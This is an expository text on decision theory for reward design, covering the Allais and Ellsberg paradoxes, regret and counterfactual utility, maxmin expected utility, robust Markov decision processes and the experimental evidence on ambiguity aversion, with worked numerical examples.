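Someone who stands by both Allais choices may deny having broken the independence axiom, on the grounds that the two ways of ending up with nothing are different outcomes. On the first machine, a person who gambles and loses has turned down a certain million. On the second, they would probably have had nothing anyway. The proof that no reward fits both choices assigns the same total reward to both results, which assumes that what the person was offered isn't part of the outcome.

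If the same prize can count as a different outcome in each gamble, some reward function fits any pair of choices. Anyone whose choices looked inconsistent could redescribe the outcomes this way, so the defence is only as good as the reason for treating the two results as different.

### Regret and disappointment

David Bell, and Graham Loomes with Robert Sugden, proposed a reason in 1982. In their *regret theory*, people compare what they got with what the other option would have given them. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, study a version in which each option has its own separate draw. A person picks X over Y when

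$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\; g\big(u(x_i) - u(y_j)\big) > 0,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that X pays $x_i$ and $q_j$ is the chance that Y pays $y_j$. The function $g$ turns a difference in utility into regret or its opposite, rejoicing, with $g(-d) = -g(d)$. If $g$ is a straight line, this is expected utility. To produce the Allais pattern, one large difference must count for more than the same difference split in two:

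$$g(u(5M) - u(0)) > g(u(5M) - u(1M)) + g(u(1M) - u(0)).$$

The function $g(d) = d^3$ has this property. Suppose the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 1.2 for 5 million. In the first question, the gamble beats the sure million by 0.2 with probability 0.10 and falls short by 1 with probability 0.01. The sum is 0.10 × 0.008 − 0.01 × 1, or about −0.009, so the person takes the million. In the second question, the sum for the 10% chance of 5 million is 0.089 × 1.728 + 0.011 × 0.008 − 0.099 × 1, or about 0.055, so the person takes that chance.

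Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan also work through a case with logarithmic utility and regret that grows exponentially. At one strength of regret, someone who starts with less than about $21,000 shows the Allais pattern, while anyone richer picks the riskier option in both choices. Shrinking the prizes has the same effect as raising the person's wealth, which fits the experiments in which the pattern was rarer with small prizes.

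These results depend on a separate draw for each option. In Savage's table, one ticket determines the payoff of both options. Tickets 12 to 100 then pay the same whichever option the person chooses, so they contribute $g(0) = 0$, and the remaining tickets are identical in the two questions. The sum is therefore −0.009 in both questions, and the person should choose the safer option each time. This version of regret theory can't explain someone who makes the usual choices when shown Savage's table.

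The informal argument from regret has a similar gap. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) uses Kahneman and Tversky's prizes and odds, in British pounds, and has a single draw from 100 tickets determine what both options pay. In both choices, ticket 1 is the only one on which the safe option pays £2,400 and the risky option pays nothing. People reason that if they take the risky option in the second choice and get nothing, they would almost certainly have got nothing from the safe option too.

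That is true, but they are also far more likely to get nothing. In the first choice, there is a 1% chance of getting nothing, and anyone who does has certainly missed £2,400. In the second, there is a 67% chance of getting nothing, and only one in 67 of those who do has missed £2,400. The overall chance of having missed the money is 1% in both. The argument therefore needs an additional assumption, which may well be true, that suspecting a 1-in-67 chance of having missed the money hurts less than 1/67 as much as knowing for certain.

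*Disappointment theory*, which Bell (1985) and Loomes and Sugden (1986) developed, compares the result with what the person expected from the option they chose. Suppose a prize loses half a dollar of value for each dollar it falls below the lottery's average. A sure 3,000 is then worth 3,000, and an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 − 320 = 2,880. A 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 469, and a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 480. This reproduces the common ratio pattern. The refused option doesn't affect these values, so it doesn't matter whether the same ticket decides both options.

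### Utility over what would have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, generalize this kind of reply. They define an outcome as the decision together with the results of every option, including the ones the person didn't choose. A *counterfactual utility* assigns a number to each such combination. If preferences over lotteries on these combinations satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then by the usual theorem they can be represented by expected counterfactual utility.

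Their example is the common ratio pattern with the usual prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, and they use a utility from Bell. If the chosen option pays $y$ and the other would have paid $y'$, the utility is

$$y + 1 - e^{-\lambda (y - y')}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of regret. Rejoicing adds at most 1, while regret grows exponentially with the amount missed. The expected values below assume separate draws and $\lambda = 0.003$.

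| Option | Average prize | Average regret and rejoicing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

The person takes the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, as most people do. Koch and colleagues report that this holds for any $\lambda$ of at least 0.003. Solving for indifference in the first choice gives an exact threshold near 0.0023. At 0.002, regret is too weak, and the person chooses the chance of 4,000 both times.

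The 4,000 gamble carries the same regret in both choices, because each time there is a 20% chance of getting nothing while the other option pays 3,000. In the first choice, taking the sure 3,000 rules out getting nothing while the gamble pays, but in the second, taking the 25% chance of 3,000 leaves a 15% chance of getting nothing and missing 4,000. So in this model, people gamble in the second choice because the safer option no longer protects them from that regret.

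The numbers are hard to take literally. A loss of 23,000 dollars has a utility of −23,000 when there is no rejected alternative to regret, so this person would rather lose 23,000 dollars than hold a 25% chance of 3,000 after turning down a 20% chance of 4,000. The example uses a linear utility for money, so regret alone has to explain the choices.

Under the fuller description, the two choices no longer violate independence. When outcomes are only sums of money, the second choice is the first with a three-quarters chance of nothing mixed in. When each outcome also includes the decision, the second choice contains the first with a weight of only one sixteenth, and the remaining fifteen sixteenths differ between the two options. The options therefore share no third lottery that could be cancelled, so the axiom does not constrain the pair of choices.

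Koch and colleagues also show that we return to ordinary utility if we assume that, for a given decision, the person is indifferent to what the other options would have yielded. Bradley and Stefánsson call a closely related assumption *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens matters. They show that it is distinct from independence, although defenders of independence often appeal to it.

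The reply can still be tested. The first choice can be placed behind the gate described earlier, which gives it the overall odds of the second choice, with the gate closing for both options at once. When it closes, both options pay nothing and there is no regret, so a person with Bell's utility keeps choosing 3,000. If people switch to 4,000 behind a shared gate, regret of this form isn't the explanation.

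### Regret as a reward

In a small decision process with regret in its reward, a screen shows an offer, the agent presses one of two buttons, and the machine pays. The reward is the prize in thousands of dollars, minus 2 if the agent gets nothing after refusing a sure payment.

| Offer on the screen | Safer button | Riskier button |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 3 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 |
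| 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

The agent makes both of the usual choices, and would with any penalty above 1. The reward depends on the history because what the agent turned down can't be inferred from the payout alone. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has refused a sure payment makes the reward Markov.

The same reward would also lead the agent to pay up to 200 dollars to have the sure 3,000 removed before it chooses. With both options available, the best it can do is 3. With only the gamble available, there would be nothing to regret, and the gamble would be worth 3.2. Some people might also pay to spare themselves the regret. If the person whose preferences the designer is copying would not, the reward matches their two choices but misrepresents their reason for making them.

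Modelling regret about a risky option requires more information. If the machine shows what the other button would have paid, that observation becomes part of the history, and the reward can use Bell's formula. If it shows only the odds, the reward can instead subtract the average regret given those odds and the agent's own payout. This leaves every policy's expected total unchanged, but to compute the average, the designer must know whether the two draws are linked.

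Experience with the machine can't show how the two draws are related, because nobody ever sees both payouts. Koch and Imai proved in earlier work that observed data determine the expected utility in every case only when the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. With two options, such a utility ranks the available policies in the same order as some utility that ignores the refused option. So with two options, any regret that affects behaviour depends on an assumption about how the draws are related.

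If the agent never observes the offer, its history is the same whether or not it refused a sure payment. A reward computed from that history can't penalize regret in one case and not the other. To do that, the reward has to depend on information outside the agent's trajectory, such as the designer's own record of the offers. The framework of Bowling and colleagues allows this, since its outcomes can be the designer's observations while the agent receives only a number.

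### Which differences may count

If the description of an outcome may include the options the person refused, choices from different menus cannot violate either transitivity or independence. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in 1991 with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome, his preferences no longer form a cycle. But the same redescription removes every such cycle, so transitivity would no longer constrain anyone's choices.

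Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a less sympathetic example. Herb wants only the highest return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen. But he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of holding Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" and "Fiat when Volkswagen is not on offer" count as different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

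Broome argues that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Staying at home can be worse when it is cowardly, so Maurice may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when it isn't. In the Allais case, Broome accepts regret as part of the outcome if it matters to the person. Applying this rule requires judging which preferences are rational, and Broome concludes that checking them for consistency isn't enough. He uses that conclusion against the view, associated with David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another.

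Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply without circularity. Suppose Maurice would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after declining to climb one. To know whether the feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice is reasonable to treat the outcome as different. It is also unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't count if feeling silly does.

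Other philosophers have tried to avoid judging the preferences themselves. James Dreier proposed asking Maurice about choices he can never face, such as whether he would prefer home without the cowardice to mountaineering. Under this test, Maurice's preferences are consistent if his answers fit the new description. Filipović replies that Herb could pass too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, holds that a description must include everything that matters to the person before anyone applies the axioms, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović answers that the pairings do matter to Herb, so the missing theory would have to settle whether a description can include them. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity don't hold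 in every domain.

For someone designing a reward, Dreier's test is more useful than this exchange suggests. The designer wants to know whether a description captures what the person cares about, and doesn't need to prove that caring about it is rational. Adding an extra outcome to the description helps only if it predicts more than the two choices it was added to explain. The designer can then test it by checking, for example, whether the person would pay to have a sure offer withdrawn, or would switch choices when both options depend on the same initial chance event.

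A utility can satisfy the axioms on the larger space without being sensible. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a person must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, the first of which kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Suppose the utility is 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed, 0.5 for surviving with the second when the first would have killed, and 0 otherwise. If the guns' outcomes are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.12, for the first gun and 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6, or about 0.07, for the second, so the person picks the deadlier gun while satisfying all four axioms.

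Koch and colleagues respond that the same numbers could be reasonable for a judge who is deciding whether to release a defendant or demand bail, and who thinks causing harm by intervening is worse than failing to prevent it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also concedes Broome's point, since a view about which counterfactuals matter separates the judge from the roulette player.

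### A gamble whose result nobody tells you

Regret and disappointment are the most natural grounds for treating "nothing" as two different outcomes, and we can remove both. Suppose the prizes go to a charity, the chooser will never learn what it received, and nobody at the charity knows about the choice. Taking the sure million would still bring some peace of mind, so suppose the chooser will also forget the whole episode immediately. Would they still take the sure million in the first question and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second?

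The explanations differ in what they allow here, and they also differ when a single ticket settles both options.

| Explanation of the Allais pattern | Can it persist when the chooser never learns the result and forgets the choice? | Can it persist when one ticket, shown afterwards, settles both options? |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings of regret, as in Bell's formula | No | No |
| Feelings of disappointment | No | Yes |
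| Concern about what would have happened, with Bell's formula | Yes | No |
| Probability weighting | Yes | Yes |

Someone who keeps to the usual choices for the charity could still say that getting nothing is worse for the charity when it could have had a certain million. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case where such a concern seems right. Two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, and many people think it better to draw lots than simply to give the kidney to either of them. No utility that depends only on who gets the kidney can express this, because an average of two numbers is never higher than both. The lottery seems to improve the outcome even if nobody feels any different, because the patient who loses had a chance.

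The charity case is harder to defend in this way. Drawing lots removes a complaint that the losing patient could otherwise make. But a charity left with nothing is equally badly off after either question, and the chooser risked its money in both. The chooser would have to argue that giving up a certainty on someone else's behalf is wrong in itself, apart from the 1% chance of leaving them with nothing. Under Broome's rule, leaving the charity with nothing after the first question and doing so after the second are different outcomes only if that argument succeeds.

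If the choices still violate independence when the outcomes include everything that matters, no reward over those outcomes can express them. The chooser may be weighting probabilities, or may have made a mistake, as Savage decided he had. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, argue that a person can coherently correct such a mistake by reasoning as Savage did, but that his example doesn't entitle outsiders to find mistakes in other people's preferences. A designer who still wanted to reproduce the choices would have to penalize the agent for a loss that makes the charity no worse off and that no one will notice.

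## When the probabilities are unknown: Ellsberg choices and reward

Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which people know only some of the odds, whereas in the Allais choices they know all of them. In the version that EconPort describes, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if it has a colour you bet on.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
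|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Let $b$ be the probability of drawing black, so that yellow has probability $2/3 - b$. Someone who prefers red to black must think $b$ is below 1/3. Black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 and red or yellow with probability $1 - b$, so someone who prefers black or yellow must think $b$ is above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both choices.

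A different utility for money doesn't remove the contradiction, because there are only two prizes. Probability weighting doesn't remove it either, because the contradiction arises for anyone who assigns one probability to each colour and never prefers a lower chance of winning to a higher one. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that one can't infer even approximate probabilities from such choices, although he thought the behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

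### The sure-thing principle

Leonard Savage's axioms apply to choices like these because they don't take probabilities as given. A person chooses between acts, each with a result in every possible state of the world, and the person's probabilities follow from their preferences. The relevant axiom here is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two acts have the same result in some states, changing that shared result doesn't change which act the person prefers.

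Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and therefore decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example better fits a simpler dominance rule, since it involves only two acts and the sure-thing principle compares two pairs. They use a race between three horses instead. If you prefer betting on horse A to betting on horse B, you should also prefer betting on A and C together to betting on B and C together, because C pays the same either way. Their payoff table is the same as the urn's, with the horses in place of red, black and yellow.

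When the probabilities are known, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to independence. Allais choices conflict with valuing lotteries linearly in known probabilities, while Ellsberg choices conflict with having a single set of probabilities at all. A person can make either kind of choice without making the other. For example, someone who weights probabilities as in prospect theory, but thinks black and yellow equally likely, may make the Allais choices and will be indifferent between the two bets in each Ellsberg choice.

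The principle sounds more convincing for the horses than for the urn, because adding a prize for yellow changes which of the two bets has known odds. A bet on red alone wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black alone wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. With yellow added, the bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, and the bet on red or yellow with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A person who cares about knowing the odds therefore has a reason to care about yellow, even though it pays the same on both bets.

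### What a reward maximizer does with the urn

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a win and puts a probability $q_k$ on each possible number $k$ of black balls, from 0 to 60. Its probability of drawing black is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{60} q_k\,\frac{k}{90},$$

which is the average number of black balls divided by 90. If it has no reason to favour black over yellow, the average is 30 and the probability is 1/3. The expected reward is then 1/3 for either single colour and 2/3 for either pair, so the agent is indifferent in both choices.

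How unsure the agent is about the urn makes no difference to these values. An agent that is certain there are 30 black balls values each of the four bets exactly as an agent that thinks 0 and 60 equally likely does. An agent that expects more than 30 black balls prefers black in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. An agent that expects fewer prefers red in the first and red or yellow in the second. None of these agents strictly prefers both of the bets that people usually choose.

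A designer could still reproduce the usual choices by subtracting a small amount of reward whenever the agent takes a bet with unknown odds. This counts the kind of bet as part of the outcome, so it needs the same justification as a reward that accounts for regret: the person would have to dislike taking such a bet, whatever its result.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989. In *maxmin expected utility*, a person has a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions instead of one, and values an act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set:

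$$V(f) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)].$$

With a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the bets have the following values.

| Bet | Single estimate of 30 black balls | Worst case, 0 to 60 black balls | Worst case, 20 to 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Red or yellow | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

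Both worst-case columns give the usual choices. The narrower set is closer to Ellsberg's view that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it.

For a fixed urn composition, the rule is ordinary expected utility. It violates the sure-thing principle because the worst composition depends on the bet. With the wider set, the worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls, and the worst urn for a bet on red or yellow has 60 black balls. CVaR violates independence in a similar way, because it scores each lottery using that lottery's own benchmark.

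The rule also violates independence for mixtures of bets. With the wider set, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two you hold, your chance of winning is $\frac{1}{2}b + \frac{1}{2}(2/3 - b) = 1/3$, whatever the value of $b$. The mixture is therefore worth 1/3, although independence requires a mixture of two equally good options to be no better than either. When all the odds are known, the set contains a single distribution and maxmin reduces to expected utility. A maxmin chooser can therefore make the Ellsberg choices without making the Allais ones.

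A softer version gives a weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and $1 - \alpha$ to the best. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, show that choices can't separate this weight from the width of the set. For the urn, a weight of 3/4 on the worst case over all compositions gives the same values as a pure worst case over urns with 15 to 45 black balls. An observer of these choices therefore can't tell how much of the caution comes from pessimism and how much from doubt about the urn.

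### Robust decision processes

In a sequential problem, the unknown probabilities are usually the ones that govern transitions between states. A policy then no longer determines one lottery over trajectories. It determines a separate lottery for each transition model that might be true. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard way to plan in this situation, which is to look for the policy with the best worst case:

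$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible transition models. In applications it typically contains every model within a certain distance of the model estimated from data.

Everything inside the brackets is the same as before. The designer still writes a reward function, and for each model the agent still adds up discounted rewards and takes the expected value. The agent then takes the minimum of these values over the models, whereas a Bayesian agent would average them. The reward function therefore still describes which trajectories are good and by how much, but robust planning generally does not rank policies by expected reward.

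The minimum also makes planning harder. Ordinary planners use *dynamic programming*, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. To do the same with a worst case, the planner must find the worst transition probabilities separately at each state. This gives the right answer only if all those worst cases can be true together.

Suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.5 or go through two rooms. In the first room, it draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and receives 1 if the ball is black. It puts the ball back, then draws again in the second room and receives 1 if the ball is yellow. If a fraction $b$ of the balls are black, the expected total from the rooms is $b + (2/3 - b) = 2/3$. This is the same for every possible urn, so the agent should go through the rooms. A planner that assumes the worst case separately in each room assumes there are no black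 balls in the first and no yellow balls in the second, which could only both be true if the urn's contents changed between the rooms. It therefore values the rooms at 0 and takes the 0.5.

The condition that rules out this mistake is *rectangularity*. A set of models is rectangular by state, or *s-rectangular*, if it is a product

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the possible transition probabilities out of state $s$. Any choice from one state's set can then go with any choice from another's. The set for the two rooms isn't rectangular, because the same $b$ appears in both. If a closed rectangular set is also convex, so that it contains every mixture of its models, the best worst-case values satisfy an equation that a planner can solve by repeated updating:

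$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi_s(a) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,].$$

If the set is rectangular but not convex, the equation gives only the best value a policy without memory can guarantee, and a policy that learns from what it has seen may do better.

Without rectangularity, the best action in a state can depend on where the run might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent certain to start in a particular state should always take the first of two actions there. If a coin flip decides whether it starts in that state or another, the agent should choose between the two actions at random, because the worst models for the two starting points conflict. Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known or expected.

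*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, only rectangular uncertainty sets are compatible with dynamic programming. These sets are products over states or, more narrowly, over state-action pairs. Some looser conditions work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but a rectangular set then gives the same results. A designer who knows that one hidden quantity affects many states therefore has to choose between a hard planning problem and a set that includes impossible combinations of probabilities.

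When the set is both rectangular and convex, an optimal policy needs no memory. Grand-Clément also proves that the maximum and minimum can then be swapped, so some single model in the set makes the robust policy optimal for ordinary expected reward. In any one problem, the robust agent therefore acts as a reward maximizer with a pessimistic enough model might, but the model may have to change across problems. In the urn example, betting on red rather than black is optimal if there are at most 30 black balls, and betting on black or yellow rather than red or yellow is optimal if there are at least 30. Both choices are optimal only if there are exactly 30 black balls, and the agent is then indifferent between bets where the person has a preference.

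### How common the Ellsberg pattern is

Experimenters often use a simpler version with two urns. One contains 50 black and 50 white balls, and the other contains 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers the first urn whichever colour they bet on is *ambiguity averse*. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets's review of 39 experimental studies, in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59%.

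This figure may be too low because of how experimenters pay people. They often pick one of a participant's choices at random and pay only for that one. A participant who treats the whole experiment as one gamble can bet on black in one question and white in another, and the random pick then works like the coin that removes the ambiguity. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimated that about half of ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices this way. According to Dembo and colleagues, the payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in that experiment.

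The strength of ambiguity aversion matters as well as how many people have it. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white in unknown proportions. They looked for the probability of red at which people became indifferent between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds. Treating black and white as equally likely predicted people's choices better than the alternatives did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary influence.

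### Ambiguity and two-stage lotteries

Some people may dislike the unknown urn because they have trouble with any two-stage gamble, in which chance first fills the urn and then draws the ball. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. Participants picked which colour to bet on for each urn, so they had no reason to fear that the urn was stacked against them. They then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars per urn for one group and 20 for another.

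| Contents of the urn | Average price, $2 prize (104 people) | Average price, $20 prize (38 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2: unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3: a random draw sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4: all red or all black, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Bets on urns 1, 3 and 4 each have a known one-half chance of winning. Only 23 of the 142 participants priced all three the same, and 22 of those 23 gave the unknown urn that price too. Of the other 119, only 6 gave the unknown urn the same price as urn 1. If pricing the three known urns equally were unrelated to pricing the unknown urn the same as urn 1, we would expect only four or five of the 23 to do both.

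Seventeen of those 22 asked for half the prize every time. They may have calculated the expected value or just picked a round number, but the association remains when they are excluded.

These results count against maxmin in its standard form, which predicts that an ambiguity-averse person will price urn 2 below the other three and price those three equally. Only one participant did this. Halevy notes that a version of the theory without known probabilities makes no prediction about urns 3 and 4, so the result doesn't refute every form of maxmin. But it suggests that many Ellsberg choices come from a general difficulty with, or dislike of, uncertainty that is resolved in stages. If those choices are mistakes in combining probabilities, a designer has little reason to build the same pattern into an agent.

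A later paper, *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, reports a much looser link between attitudes to ambiguity and mispricing two-stage lotteries, since most ambiguity-neutral participants also mispriced them. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers and found that most combined known probabilities correctly when the numbers were simple enough. Their attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to how they handled a second stage with subjective probabilities than one with known probabilities. Difficulty combining probabilities therefore probably explains only part of the Ellsberg pattern.

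### Choices from many budgets

A few questions about urns can't show how well expected utility describes a person's choices overall. Dembo and colleagues analysed data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions. In each round, they divided a budget between three accounts, whose prices varied between rounds, and only one account would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. For comparison, another 168 people had done the same task knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance.

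The analysis scores how well each person's choices fit each theory. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit if we allow for the person wasting up to 10% of each budget. No one in the uncertainty experiment fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 of the 154 people fitted even the weaker assumption that they were maximizing some stable utility function. On both measures, however, scores did not differ significantly between uncertainty and risk, so hiding the probabilities did not make people detectably less consistent with expected utility.

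It did create more room for other theories.

| What the choices have to fit | Share of the 154 people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Weights on the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Any model in a broad class that allows many distributions | 68.2% |

The last class contains the other three, so it has to fit at least as well. To check whether flexibility alone explained its better fit, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random within limits that gave them the same scores as real participants for equal probabilities. Allowing many distributions improved the fit more for real participants than for simulated ones, which is good evidence that some participants responded to ambiguity.

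When all the probabilities were known, the gain from dropping expected utility was about a fifth as large as the inconsistency that remained. When the probabilities were unknown, the gain and the remaining inconsistency were similar in size, and the gain was larger for 80 of the 154 people. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was only slightly above one half, the value at which the rule becomes expected utility. A rule that put nearly all the weight on the worst case over every possible proportion fitted people's choices very badly, with average scores of about 0.62 to 0.65. Most people in this experiment were a little cautious about unknown odds, and a pure worst-case agent would be a poor model of them.

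### Caution or wasted information?

Planning for the worst case can give an agent with little data a probabilistic guarantee about its return. Suppose a procedure for building the set of models from data captures the true model 95% of the time. Grand-Clément points out that the robust policy then earns at least its worst-case return with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't require a prior, and it may matter more than a slightly higher average return if the estimates are rough and a failure would do serious harm.

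Unknown odds can also be worse for an ordinary risk-averse agent that has to make the same bet repeatedly. Halevy describes an argument he developed with Vincent Feltkamp, in which two balls are drawn with replacement from each urn and the agent bets on the same colour both times. The chance of losing both bets is 25% with five balls of each colour, 35% when a random draw sets the number of red balls, and 50% when all the balls are the same colour, although the average number of wins is the same in each case. People may have learned to avoid unknown odds in situations like this and carried the habit over to single draws. The argument is relevant to a policy that will run in many copies, since an error in its model affects all of them at once. But a concave utility of the combined result already accounts for this without a worst-case rule.

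*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends Ellsberg choices by pointing to the growth of a gambler's wealth. It argues that average growth is lower when the odds are uncertain, because growth is a concave function of the probability of winning. For a fixed stake $f$, however, the essay's own formula is

$$g(p) = p\,\log(1+f) + (1-p)\,\log(1-f),$$

which is linear in $p$, so uncertainty about $p$ leaves the average unchanged. The essay's other argument is sounder. A gambler who knows the odds can choose the best stake, and one who doesn't will bet too much or too little. This is a good reason to want to learn the odds, and a Bayesian would agree. It isn't a reason to prefer an urn with known even odds. At an even-money payout such an urn offers no growth at all, whereas a gambler who could find out that the other urn was mostly black would make money from it.

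The case against ambiguity aversion is that it ignores information. Nothing about Ellsberg's urn favours yellow over black, and a Bayesian uses that symmetry to put the chance of black at 1/3. A maxmin chooser who considers every possible composition ignores the symmetry. Because the urn might contain no black balls, they value the 100-dollar bet on black at nothing and would rather have one cent. Yet they could toss a coin to choose between black and yellow, which gives a chance of exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Since the toss is free, it is hard to see why anyone should pay extra to bet on red, whose chance is also 1/3. The coin helps only if the chooser doesn't reconsider after it lands, which is a matter of dynamic consistency.

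Worst-case planning can also give an agent no incentive to learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount of 0.9, tossing a coin every time has an expected return of 2.37. Tossing a coin only for the first choice, then using what it revealed, has an expected return of 4.29, whichever button works.

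Now suppose instead that the first button works with a fixed but unknown probability $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1/2$ there is nothing useful to learn, and every policy has a return of 2.37. At every other value of $p$, an agent that repeats its first choice if it worked, and otherwise switches permanently, does better than the coin-tosser. But both have the same worst case, so the robust objective ranks them equally. A Bayesian agent that gave any weight to values of $p$ other than 1/2 would prefer to learn.

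A narrower set of probabilities reduces these drawbacks, but someone has to choose it. If the urn can hold only 20 to 40 black balls, a person with linear utility values the bet on black at about 22 dollars instead of nothing. Data from earlier draws could justify those limits. Without such data, choosing 20 rather than 10 as the lower limit is as much a judgement about the urn as choosing a Bayesian prior.

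## How an agent that violates independence can plan and act over time

An agent that violates independence can make a single choice without trouble by valuing each option as a whole and taking the best. But an agent in an environment acts many times, and between actions it learns how some of the risks turned out. It may then prefer to depart from the plan it made at the start, which never happens to an expected-utility maximizer.

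### The second Allais choice in two stages

The second Allais choice is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. The same odds can arise in two stages. First, a draw leaves the agent with nothing 89% of the time. The other 11% of the time, the agent chooses between a sure 1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. A plan to gamble at the second stage therefore has a 10% chance of 5 million overall (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10).

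Suppose the agent weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 to winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million.

| When the agent compares | Sure million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $w(0.11) \times 1 = 0.195$ | $w(0.10) \times 1.2 = 0.224$ |
| On reaching the second stage | 1 | $w(10/11) \times 1.2 = 0.87$ |

Before the draw, the agent prefers to plan on gambling. If it reaches the second stage, it prefers the sure million. The plan already allowed for reaching that stage, since it only specified what to do there. The preference changes because the agent gives extra weight to certainty. Choosing the million raises the chance of winning from 10% to 11% before the draw, but from 91% to 100% afterwards.

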